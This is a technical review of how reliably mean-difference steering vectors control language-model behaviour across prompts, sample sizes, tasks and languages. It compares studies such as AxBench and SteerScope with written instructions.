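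These reversals call for some caution. The score was the probability of one chosen first token minus that of an opposing token, and the reported examples were small, between −0.006 and −0.028. As defined, the score does not measure change from the unsteered model, so a negative value may partly reflect the model's existing preference. The refusal result is more convincing, because steering that should have increased refusals in Qwen's written answers reduced them from 78 per cent to between 36 and 44 per cent. With only 20 pairs, some of the failures may also be due to noise, unlike those Tan and colleagues found.

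A vector that detects a behaviour well can still steer the model in the opposite direction to the one intended. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports this for 15 combinations of model and concept, in each of which the vector separated examples with the concept from examples without it.

Adjusting the steering strength to each prompt may reduce the number of reversals. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, did this on ten datasets from the same collection and improved a logit score on just over 77 per cent of prompts. Their method samples several strengths and compares them by that same score, so a single strength fixed in advance would probably do worse. They also define the score differently, so the share of prompts that didn't improve can't be reliably compared with the share of anti-steerable prompts.

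### Reliable averages

The best evidence for steering comes from Raj, who tested seven behaviours in Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj computed each steering vector from 204 to 900 examples. Across 109 combinations of vector, layer and strength, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the held-out questions. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945. Random vectors and vectors computed from shuffled labels had average effects close to zero.

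This result is compatible with that of Tan and colleagues. If two thirds of prompts gained 0.25 and one third lost 0.13, the average gain would be about 0.12. With dozens or hundreds of questions in each test, that average would be fairly stable from one sample to the next, even though a third of the prompts moved the wrong way. Raj reports average gains, so the study is strong evidence that a vector's average effect carries over to similar questions, but not that the vector works on each of them.

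Raj also tested whether vectors carry over between subjects, a more demanding shift. Raj derived vectors for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, from questions about either politics or natural language processing, and tested them on the other subject. The average effect had the right sign in 14 of 16 cases, although only nine of the 16 effects were clearly different from zero. In nine cases where the vector had a clear effect on its original subject, the median vector kept 46.5 per cent of that effect on the new subject.

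Some studies have found less transfer. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025), which used a language model to judge written answers, reports that steering had no obvious effect on unfamiliar kinds of input in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Steering off Course* (2025) found that three other steering methods, none based on mean-difference vectors, were extremely brittle across models and tasks.

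### From letters to written answers

Tan and colleagues never required their models to write an answer. They defend using the logit difference between A and B because those letters consistently had the two highest logits, and because earlier work had found that a model that begins with a letter usually continues in line with that option. This makes it unlikely that they were comparing two tokens the model would never have produced. But the model might still behave differently without options to choose from, as Gao and colleagues' test of a refusal vector showed.

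Multiple-choice scores also cannot show whether longer answers have got worse. Raj chose steering strengths that kept the loss on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a set limit. At the three-point limit, accuracy on school maths problems, where the model has to write out a solution, still fell by about 10 percentage points on average. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because the test had only 64 problems and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of 56 cases.

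## What the tuning data reveals before any test

Testing a vector on written answers is slow, because someone has to generate and judge text for many prompts at several strengths. The activations used to compute a mean-difference vector are available before testing starts. If they predicted whether the vector would work on new prompts, an experimenter could drop unpromising behaviours early and collect more examples only where they would help.

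### How many examples make a stable vector

Braun measured how quickly a vector stabilises as the number of examples grows. For each of the 36 multiple-choice datasets, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Braun then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 of those pairs, 25 subsets for each size, and compared each subset's vector with the reference. For most datasets, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

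Here too, the overlap between samples raises the cosines slightly, but the earlier formula for sampling error can correct for this. A dataset that only just reaches a cosine of 0.95 with 150 pairs has noise about five times as long as the true average difference. Its 150-pair vector has a cosine of about 0.93 with the direction unlimited data would give, while a vector from three pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.33.

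The vector's effect seems to level off at a similar point. In *VSPO* (2026), a method that uses steering vectors while training a model, a score for expertise rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then flattened. Yang and colleagues compare sets of 6 to 72 examples with a full set of 144, but they chose the vector's strength using the full set, so the results for even the smallest sets depend on all 144 examples.

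Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that the amount of data also affects how strongly a model can be steered. They varied the number of examples behind each vector, steered Llama 3.1 8B at strengths from 1 to 10, and had a language model score the answers. Vectors from small sets worked best at low strengths. With larger sets, the behaviour kept increasing at higher strengths, and it took a higher strength to make the text incoherent. Bas and Novak conclude that ten examples are enough to find a direction, and that a hundred or more make it usable at higher strengths. They plot these results for only one behaviour, a vegan persona, so the exact numbers may not apply to others.

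The noise model explains this pattern well. Suppose the noise in one pair is three times as long as the true difference. Averaging ten pairs leaves noise 0.95 times as long as the difference, and averaging a hundred leaves 0.3 times. The vector from a hundred pairs gives the same push towards the behaviour with a third as much movement in irrelevant directions. It is also about a quarter shorter. Bas and Novak saw this shrinkage too, so part of the tolerance for higher strengths may come from multiplying a shorter vector.

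### Agreement between the examples

Cosine agreement measures how closely the individual pairs match the vector computed from them:

agreement = (1/n) Σ cos(dᵢ, v),

where dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i and v is the average of all n differences. Take two pairs with the differences (4, 3) and (4, −3). Their average is (4, 0), and each has a cosine of 4/5 with it, so the agreement is 0.8. If the differences are (3, 4) and (3, −4), the average is (3, 0) and the agreement is 0.6. All four differences have a length of 5, but the second two cancel more and leave a shorter vector. When all the differences are equally long, agreement is just the length of the vector divided by the length of a single difference.

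Braun reports the inverse of this ratio. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable, which corresponds to agreements of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. The lengths of the differences varied little within each dataset, and their relative spread was similar in steerable and unsteerable datasets. Braun therefore attributes unreliable steering to variation in the differences' directions, not their lengths.

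Agreement also indicates how many pairs a behaviour needs. If the noise is independent across pairs, the sampling-error formula gives the following cosines with the vector that unlimited data of the same kind would produce.

| Agreement in a large sample | 3 pairs | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | Pairs needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 64 |
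| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 103 |

Agreement is misleading in small samples, where an experimenter would most like to use it. With three pairs, each difference makes up a third of the average it is compared with. Three perpendicular differences of equal length have nothing in common, but each has a cosine of 1/√3, or 0.58, with their average. That is higher than the agreement in Braun's most steerable datasets. In the example with (3, 4) and (3, −4), the agreement was 0.6 even though the angle between the two differences is more than 90 degrees.

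With few prompts, a better measure is the average cosine between the differences from different pairs, which is near zero when the differences are unrelated. An average of 0.25 corresponds to a large-sample agreement of 0.5. Three pairs give only three cosines, so the estimate will be rough.

### Separation between the two classes

The discriminability index, d′, ignores which examples form a pair. It reduces each activation to one number, its position along the steering vector, and divides the gap between the two class averages by the typical spread within a class:

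d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²)),

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions with and without the behaviour, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances. Suppose two German answers lie at 6 and 10 and two English ones at 0 and 4. The averages are 8 and 2 and both variances are 4, so d′ = 6/2 = 3. If the spread were three times as large, d′ would be 1. For bell-shaped distributions, a dividing line halfway between the averages puts 7 per cent of examples on the wrong side at d′ = 3 and 31 per cent at d′ = 1.

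A dataset can have high agreement but a low d′. Suppose the egg answers lie at 10 on the line in German and 8 in English, and the rice answers lie at 20 and 18. Switching to German adds 2 to both, so the pairs agree perfectly. But d′ is only 0.4, because changing the subject of the question moves the activation much further than changing the language does. If the model switched to German at a fixed position on the line, the two questions would need very different strengths to reach it.

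Small samples also inflate d′. If the noise spreads evenly over 100 dimensions, three examples per class with meaningless labels will typically give a d′ of about 8, because the line follows the chance difference between the two groups. An experimenter with few examples should therefore compute d′ on examples that were not used to make the vector.

Fitted classifiers are even more prone to this. In Braun's less steerable datasets, the two classes overlapped along the steering vector, but classifiers trained on the same activations found directions along which the classes barely overlapped. This is little evidence that averaging missed a clean direction, because Braun trained the classifiers on 1,000 activations with 4,096 dimensions each, and a linear classifier can almost always separate that few points perfectly, even with random labels.

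### Whether the measurements predict steering

Braun and colleagues found that datasets with higher agreement and higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the relationship in their six newer models, using half of each dataset to compute the vector and half to measure steerability. Depending on the model, steerability had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with their signal-to-noise ratio and 0.63 to 0.82 with cosine agreement. More elaborate descriptions of the activations' geometry predicted steerability less well.

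Each data point was one dataset at one layer, so the correlation could have come from some layers being better for every behaviour. After controlling for the layer, the correlation across all models was still 0.74, and this is the figure that matters for choosing between behaviours. At that size, the ratio accounts for a little over half the variation in steerability, so it is useful for ranking behaviours but cannot guarantee that any one of them will work.

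Some of the correlation may be due only to the length of the vectors. Differences that agree in direction cancel less and leave a longer vector, which has a larger effect at the same nominal strength. Tan and colleagues scaled all the vectors for a dataset to the same length, but both of these later studies steered with unscaled vectors. Two findings suggest that length doesn't explain the whole correlation. On the personality and attitude datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that the squared length of the vector was a worse predictor than the signal-to-noise ratio in five of six models. Braun and colleagues found fewer reversals where agreement was high, whereas lengthening a vector enlarges a small effect without changing its sign.

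Bas and Novak, by contrast, found almost no correlation (−0.045) across 50 behaviours between how well separated their positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. With 50 data points, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a true correlation of 0.7 would be very unlikely to produce this result by chance.

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because "separation" means different things in them. Bas and Novak measured the gap between the classes without dividing it by the spread within them, so a gap of 6 counts the same whether the spread is 2 or 6, although d′ is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. It is also unclear what the gap is, since they describe it in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the example texts express the trait. The latter would measure the quality of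 the examples, not how the model represents the behaviour.

The studies also define success differently. The multiple-choice studies measure how much steering changes an answer, whereas Bas and Novak average the trait scores of the steered answers without subtracting the unsteered model's score. A model that is already agreeable will therefore score well on agreeableness even with a useless vector. Fan and colleagues avoid this problem by excluding every prompt on which the unsteered model already shows the concept.

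The result also depends more on steering strength when it is measured on written answers. In Bas and Novak's experiments, trait scores rose and then fell as strength grew, while relevance and coherence fell throughout. Across all their steered answers, relevance averaged 44 out of 100 and coherence 49, compared with about 80 and 88 when they described the persona in the prompt instead. Many of the steered answers were therefore too degraded for a predictor of how well the behaviour carries over to be likely to work on them. Their rankings also changed between experiments. Personas such as pirates had higher peaks than personality traits in the strength experiment, but in the overall comparison personality traits scored 90.8 and personas 67.1.

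Finally, their 50 behaviours include imitating Marie Curie and other public figures, and the multiple-choice datasets contain nothing comparable. Steering scored 51.4 on these imitations and prompting scored 89.1. Text in Marie Curie's voice differs greatly from ordinary text, but adding that difference to the activations may not supply the facts a good imitation needs.

The studies are consistent with each other. Separation relative to spread predicts changes in answer-token scores, and a cruder measure of separation fails to predict trait scores in written answers. None of the three studies tested the better measures, d′ and agreement, on written answers, which matter most here. A study could test them on Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours by comparing each measure with the increase in the share of answers that are coherent and show the behaviour.

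Any measurement on tuning data gives the same value for every new prompt and steering strength, which may limit how well it can predict the outcome. Fan and colleagues instead use activations from the first six tokens of the steered answer to predict whether the steering will be too weak, successful or too strong. On concepts absent from its training data, their predictor scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives the three outcomes equal weight and has a maximum of 1. However, training the predictor required a very large collection of labelled answers, so it can't replace a test for someone who has only a few prompts and no such collection.

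### Why a stable direction can be the wrong one

Braun's comparison of seven kinds of tuning prompt shows that more stable vectors do not necessarily steer better. The standard kind appends the answer letter to the question. When the prompts had instructions and no appended letter, vectors from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the reference for most datasets. On the convergence test, ten of these pairs did as well as 150 standard ones, but the resulting vectors steered no better.

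A likely reason is a shared component, like the grams in the German recipes. If every positive example begins with one instruction and every negative example with another, any irrelevant difference between the two instructions appears in every pair, so the average quickly settles on a direction that includes it.

Suppose the behaviour's true direction has length 1 and the noise in each pair has length 3. Now suppose every pair also contains the same spurious component, which has length 3 and is perpendicular to the true direction.

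| | Without the shared component | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in a large sample | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Cosine of a 10-pair vector with its large-sample limit | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Cosine of a 10-pair vector with the behaviour's direction | 0.73 | 0.30 |

The shared component more than halves the cosine that matters, yet it improves both measures of consistency and raises d′ and the signal-to-noise ratio. A high value of any of these measurements is therefore good evidence about the behaviour only if the examples differ in little else.

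The low cosines between vectors from different kinds of tuning prompt support the same conclusion. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07 cannot both have a cosine above 0.73 with any third direction, so at least one must be well away from the "true" direction, if there is one. A dataset that was easy to steer with one kind of prompt was usually easy to steer with the others, but the effects on individual test prompts matched much less closely, and were sometimes negatively correlated. Vectors with the same average effect may therefore work on different prompts.

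A direction can also represent the right thing without influencing the output. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested five kinds of task, including naming a capital's country and completing a sum. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers, a small trained network could recover the correct answer from the activations more than 70 per cent of the time in every kind of task, but steering at the middle layers had little or no effect. Steering worked only at later layers, where the model's own output matrix could turn the activation into the right answer.

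An alternative measurement is to apply the output matrix directly to the activations at each layer and count how often the correct token comes first. Across 24 controlled concepts, the highest count at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. The measurement and the effect both concern the probability of a single token, which makes the close relationship less surprising. The "correct token" is hard to define for honesty or a polite tone. Billa also notes that steering refusal works at a middle layer.

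### Where in the text to read the activations

Even with the same examples, an experimenter has to decide which tokens' activations to record. For the German vector, they could run the model on German answers and average the activations over all the answer tokens. Or they could give the model the instruction "Answer in German" and the egg question, and record the activations at the last token before the answer begins.

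Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared such choices on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The target behaviours included mentioning a given subject, writing in a certain style, refusing and talking nonsense. An answer counted as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was readable, even if it didn't address the question. The table gives the average success rate.

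| Text that the model processes | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The best vectors came from text in which the behaviour had not yet appeared, and the worst came from the answers alone, even though the answers visibly contain the behaviour. These rates are for the best layers and strength in each case, chosen on the test questions. When Ye and colleagues chose these settings on separate questions, vectors recorded before the answer still worked better than those averaged over the answer alone.

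Their explanation is that activations just before the behaviour help to produce it, while activations after it mostly reflect what is already there. The distinction is clear in tasks such as finding antonyms, where the model has nothing left to find once it has written "small" after "big". On these tasks, vectors recorded before the answer worked far better than averages that included it. The distinction is less clear for style, because each token of an answer full of emojis also comes before more emojis.

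To check this, Ye and colleagues took vectors averaged over the instruction, question and answer, and removed the component along a direction recorded before the answer. Success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma-2-9B, from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama-3.1-8B. Much of these vectors' effect therefore comes from what precedes the behaviour, even though the vectors include the answer.

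Success rose further when they took each activation recorded before the answer and subtracted the activation for the same question and opening words without the instruction and worked examples. This subtraction removes most of what comes from the question itself. For vectors computed by averaging, it raised success from 0.601 to 0.863 in Gemma, from 0.348 to 0.546 in Llama and from 0.584 to 0.725 in Qwen, compared with an ordinary contrast between positive and negative prompts.

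These gains are hard to reconcile with Braun's conclusion that better training data cannot fix unreliable steering. Some of Braun's prompt types also use an instruction and record the last token before the answer, and they did no better than the rest. But Braun tested one model at one layer, and only in the format of the standard tuning prompts, which may have favoured the standard vectors. Braun also measured the model's preference between two answer tokens rather than its written answers. Both results could hold if a better recording position raises the average success rate in free text but does not remove the reversals on individual prompts. Ye and colleagues report only success rates, so we can't tell from their results whether the reversals remain.

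### Choosing among available examples

*Genesis Steering* tests how the choice of examples affects steering when their number is held constant. Each vector came from 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers, drawn from one of seven datasets, and was tested on whether it could switch a model between refusing and answering. Depending on the dataset, the success rate ranged from 73 to 99 per cent in Tülu-3-8B, a model with public training data, and from 67 to 96 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A prompt counted as a success if the vector worked at any of roughly ten strengths, so the success rate at a single fixed strength would be lower.

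The paper's main idea is that examples from a model's own training data should give the best vectors. The three datasets from Tülu's training averaged 6.6 percentage points higher than the other four, but most of that gap comes from one weak outside dataset. Without it, the gap is 1.2 points. The same three datasets had a larger advantage in the Llama model, which is not known to have trained on them, so they may simply be better datasets.

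Picking individual examples helped even less. *Genesis Steering* ranked examples by how likely they were to have been in the training data and computed vectors from the top 128 of each class. In Tülu, these vectors succeeded on 97 to 98 per cent of prompts, while vectors from random draws of the same size averaged 97 per cent. In Llama, they succeeded on 49 to 89 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for random draws. The lowest-ranked examples also did better in Llama than the highest-ranked.

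The paper's theory shows both why selection could help and how it can fail. Suppose a share π of the examples is representative and the others have an average activation that is off by δ. The average of all the examples is then off by (1 − π)δ, however many there are. If selection keeps a share t of the representative examples and a share f of the others, the error becomes

(1 − π)f / (πt + (1 − π)f) · δ.

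With π = 0.5, t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the error falls from 0.5δ to 0.11δ. This assumes selection leaves the average within each group unchanged. A ranking that favours a certain style of answer breaks this assumption, because it adds a new shared feature to the chosen examples. In the Llama model, the ranking also seems to have brought the two classes closer together.

Selecting finished vectors carries a related risk. As a control, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) drew 16 vectors at random from a larger collection and applied the same filters it used on the vectors from its own method. In five of the seven comparisons in which any random vector survived, the survivors had more consistent effects than a mean-difference vector. The filters included a measure of consistency, so part of this advantage came from the selection itself. Likewise, if an experimenter keeps only the pairs that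 agree most, their agreement is no longer evidence that the resulting vector will work on new prompts.

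## Free-form answers, new tasks and other languages

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, towards 500 concepts while the models followed ordinary instructions, then graded the written answers. Most of the concepts were particular words and topics rather than abstract traits. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues used the same grading in SteerScope, a test suite that compares 23 methods on the same two models and also tests them in other languages.

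### Three scores for one answer

A language model acts as the judge. It gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (R) and for fluency (F). The combined score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/R + 1/F),

or zero if any of the three is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. Scores of 2, 0 and 2 give 0, although their ordinary average is 1.33. The sentence about the Hamburg train, offered as an answer to the egg question, would be a case of this kind.

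The formula applies to each answer before any averaging, and this order affects the result. Suppose all of a model's answers are fluent, but half contain the concept and ignore the question, while the other half answer the question without the concept. The average scores are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. Averaging the combined scores of the individual answers instead gives 0, which is correct because no answer both contains the concept and answers the question.

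A high combined score does not show that the answers are correct, because the relevance judge considers only whether an answer is on topic. Advice to boil an egg for eight hours would get full marks for relevance. Individual scores are also noisy. In a check on AxBench answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.58 with those of five people, whose scores correlated at 0.57 with one another. Averaging over thousands of answers removes most of this noise, but it does not remove any scoring error that steering makes more common.

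The tuning examples may cause some of the loss of relevance. For each concept, Yang and colleagues had a language model write 72 pairs of answers, with the concept present in one answer in each pair and absent from the other. They told the model to include the concept even if the result didn't fully make sense. A method that learns to imitate such answers will also learn to stray from the question.

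### The same instructions in four other languages

To test shifted prompts, Yang and colleagues took 50 concepts and 20 instructions for each, and gave the models the same instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They treated English as the familiar language and the other four as the shift. Their retention ratio is

retention = average gain in the other four languages / gain in English,

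where the gain is the combined score with steering minus the score without it in the same language. The subtraction is important because a small model may write worse Korean than English even when nobody steers it.

The table shows six of the methods. The written instruction is a short text that another language model writes for each concept. Gated steering (A-PSR) learns directions for all layers and a gate that adjusts their strength at each token. The preference-trained vector is optimised to favour answers with the concept over answers without it. The middle columns give results for the smaller model, with English first and the other languages second.

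| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Retention, 2B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Adapter | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Gated steering | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Preference-trained vector | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.48 → 0.82 | 0.17 → 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
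| Optimised vector | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.54 → 0.77 | 0.35 → 0.52 | 0.57 | English gain too small |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.88 |

The concept usually carried over to other languages, but the quality of the answers often fell more than in English. With the mean-difference vector, the concept score rose by 0.31 both in English and in the other languages. But the losses of relevance and fluency were more than twice as large outside English, and the gain in the combined score was 0.10, compared with 0.22 in English. Relevance fell more outside English for 11 of the 13 methods with a usable English gain on the smaller model, and for 14 of 15 on the larger. Fluency fell more for 9 of the 13 and 10 of the 15.

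Yang and colleagues conclude that the target behaviour transfers more readily than the quality of the text. If an output has to be coherent as well as show the behaviour, this is a partial failure to carry over, and searching the answers only for the concept would have missed it. One exception to the pattern is FLAS, a method that trains one network to steer towards any concept from its description. On the smaller model, it lost more than half of its concept gain outside English.

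One possible reason is that the strength was right for English but too high for the other languages. If a small model is worse at Korean than at English, a smaller disturbance may be enough to disrupt its Korean. This would explain why the mean-difference vector retained 88 per cent of its gain on the larger model but only 46 per cent on the smaller. Trying several strengths in each language would test this, but Yang and colleagues deliberately kept one strength per method. A hidden push towards English is a less likely cause, at least for the mean-difference vector, because subtracting one English answer from another should remove most of it.

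Choosing that strength on the evaluation prompts could inflate the English gain and so make retention look worse, but the inflation is probably small. Each method had at most 14 candidate strengths, and for nearly all methods each candidate's average came from thousands of answers, so chance had little room to raise the best average.

A weak method can also have a high retention ratio. On the larger model, a direction taken from a linear classifier had the highest retention, 1.23, because its small gain rose from 0.21 to 0.26. The written instruction had a retention of 0.95, but it is more useful because its gains were much larger, at 1.03 and 0.98.

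### Fewer examples, and different ones

SteerScope also tests how much of a method's gain remains with fewer examples. Yang and colleagues fitted the methods on 6, 12, 36 and 72 rows and compared the results with the full 144. A row is one labelled answer, so six rows make three pairs, as in the cooking example. On the larger model, the mean-difference vector kept a relatively large share of its full gain with a few rows. Gated steering, FLAS and the adapter needed more rows to do so. HyperSteer also did well with few rows, but it relies on a network already trained on many other concepts, so it has learned from more data than those rows.

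The gain is small, so even a large share of it is small. This is clearer in a second experiment, in which Yang and colleagues drew five different sets of 24 rows for each concept and measured how much the gain varied between draws.

| Method | Average gain, 2B | Typical spread between draws, 2B | Average gain, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.79 | 0 | 1.06 |
| Gated steering | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
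| Adapter | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Preference-trained vector | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Optimised vector | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Mean-difference vector from randomly divided examples | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

On the smaller model, the mean-difference vector from 24 rows hardly worked. The spread between draws was larger than the average gain and close to the spread for randomly divided examples. On the larger model, the vector gained 0.21, about 60 per cent of its gain with all the data in the English half of the language test. The equivalent figure for the smaller model was only 12 per cent. These percentages are rough because the two experiments used different prompts, but the written instruction, which needs no examples, had scores within about 7 per cent of each other in the two experiments.

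A mean-difference vector built from a few examples can therefore work on one model and be nearly useless on another, even for the same concepts. The strengths came from the full data in every case, so someone with only 24 rows would probably do a little worse. The adapter's poor result on the larger model may have more to do with its training settings, since Yang and colleagues used a learning rate more than five times as high for that model.

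### From short questions to summaries and emails

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested whether style vectors carry over from short questions to longer writing tasks. They computed 36 vectors from the answers of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. They then added the vectors while the models summarised documents or wrote emails about them. Each style was tested on only one of these two tasks, so the experiment doesn't test whether a vector carries over from summaries to emails.

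Some styles hardly worked even on the short questions. Formal tone, informal tone, bullet points and rhetorical questions were among the ten most effective vectors in both models, while rhyme, screenplays and tweets were among the ten least effective. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that a vector suits styles that affect the whole answer evenly. This makes sense because steering applies the same vector at every token, but a rhyme only matters at the end of a line.

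Many styles became weaker on the longer tasks, more of them in summaries than in emails. Writing in the second person and dividing the text with headers transferred poorly in both models. Tweet style, however, became much stronger.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to the change of task. Subbiah and colleagues chose each vector's layer and strength on five of the questions they had used to compute it, so the scores on short questions are a best case. They also used one language model to score the short answers from 0 to 100 and another to score the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Finally, the comparison doesn't subtract the scores of unsteered text, and even without steering, a summary may resemble a tweet more than an answer about exercise does. Scoring new short questions with the second model would separate these explanations. The study is still good evidence that a strength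 tuned on short questions may fail on a longer task.

Subbiah and colleagues also added two vectors at once. This resembles testing the first vector on a new prompt, because the second vector changes the activations to which the first is added. With Qwen, the method of combining them that kept the text most coherent (97 out of 100) lowered the style score by 40 points out of 100, compared with using each vector alone. Adding the vectors at different layers lowered the style score by only 27 points, but coherence dropped to 41. With four vectors, most methods produced text that showed the styles barely or not at all.

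Broader properties seem to carry over better to new tasks. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, computed mean-difference vectors from 100 pairs of texts and used them to steer summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, usually on 250 articles not used to compute the vectors. Topic, sentiment and readability all moved in the intended direction. Toxicity appeared only at steering strengths that also badly damaged the text, probably because the models' safety training works against it. The study reports results over a wide range of strengths, so its main finding doesn't depend on picking one favourable strength.

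Vectors from multiple-choice questions had more mixed effects on written answers. Raj kept the steering strengths chosen on multiple-choice data and tested three behaviours on 24 open questions each, with a judge scoring the behaviour from 0 to 4. Steering moved the average flattery score in the intended direction, from 2.29 down to 1.35 when steering against flattery and up to 2.77 when steering towards it. Steering against refusal lowered its score from 2.62 to 2.25, but steering towards refusal also lowered it, to 2.51.

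These averages leave out some of the worst failures. Raj dropped a question for a given model if any of its three answers failed to end within the limit. This removed only 12 of 288 cases, but all 12 came from Llama 3.1. Seven of them occurred when steering against refusal, which is 29 per cent of the 24 questions for that model and behaviour.

### What stronger steering costs

Raising the steering strength to fix a weak effect usually makes the text worse. In AxBench, it made answers less relevant for every steering method. As strength increased, the concept score mostly kept rising at later layers, but rose and then fell at earlier ones.

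In Braun and colleagues' summaries, the models began to invent facts that suited the target as the steering strength rose, and they repeated the same words over and over only at higher strengths. Invented facts were more common when the models were steered on sentiment than on readability, plausibly because a cheerful summary of a grim article needs new facts and simpler wording does not. They are a bigger problem for testing than repetition, because a fluent summary on the right topic with a few false details would pass most automatic checks. Larger models could be steered more strongly before either problem appeared.

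Raj tried to contain the damage in advance by setting limits on lost benchmark accuracy. For each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and steering direction, Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the estimated loss, plus a margin for uncertainty, within the limit. The chosen strengths then had to pass again on new questions, on both behaviour and accuracy.

| Permitted loss of accuracy | Combinations with a non-zero strength | Behaviour held up | Both held up |
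|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 | 23 | 9 |
| 3 percentage points | 55 | 48 | 40 |
| 5 percentage points | 56 | – | 43 |

With the tightest limit, the other 32 combinations ended up with no steering. Where Raj did steer, the behaviour nearly always held up on new questions, and most failures were on accuracy. Some of these failures may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than real harm. With 1,500 questions, if steering changes 5 per cent of the answers and corrects as many as it spoils, the margin of uncertainty is about one percentage point, so a vector that does no net harm could fail the strictest test.

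### Steering compared with a written instruction

In AxBench, a written instruction averaged 0.89 on the combined score, higher than every steering method. The mean-difference vector averaged 0.24 and the optimised vector 0.03. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, so reusing prompts did not inflate these scores.

The optimised vector's low score reflects how Wu and colleagues trained it, at a fixed strength, more than the limits of optimised vectors in general. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) compare its score of 0.07 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B with 0.66 for a vector trained at varying strengths. When they trained the strength together with the direction, the score rose to 0.74, slightly above the 0.70 for a written instruction. On Gemma-2-9B the same change raised the score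 from 0.02 to 0.82, but the instruction scored 1.08.

SteerScope compares the methods on a wider range of side effects. Yang and colleagues average the losses on eleven measures, including relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. No activation steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than the written instruction without also causing more side effects. Gated steering came closest to being an attractive alternative on the larger model, where it raised the concept score by 1.30 points with an average loss of 12 per cent of each measure's range.

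This result hardly depends on how much weight each measure gets. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in over 99.8 per cent of them no rival beat the instruction on both counts. When they concentrated the weight on a few measures, the figure fell to 89 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger. Even so, someone who needs the strongest possible effect might choose gated steering and accept its side effects.

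Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) also favour prompting in *Mind the Performance Gap*, though their evidence is weaker than it first appears. They tested Auto Steer, a tool that picks and adjusts interpretable features of a model's activations, on 14 behaviours such as being funny or empathetic. The models had to write out their reasoning on 171 exam questions.

| Model and method | Behaviour (0–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Correct answers |
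|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% |
| Llama 8B, instruction | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 86% |
| Llama 70B, instruction | 3.11 | 4.95 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |

Auto Steer clearly did harm. But the instruction barely changed the behaviour, especially in the larger model, so we would expect it to preserve accuracy. A fairer comparison would use a more forceful instruction or a weaker setting of Auto Steer, so that both changed the behaviour by the same amount. Sprejer and colleagues also counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, so some of the lost accuracy may come from formatting errors.

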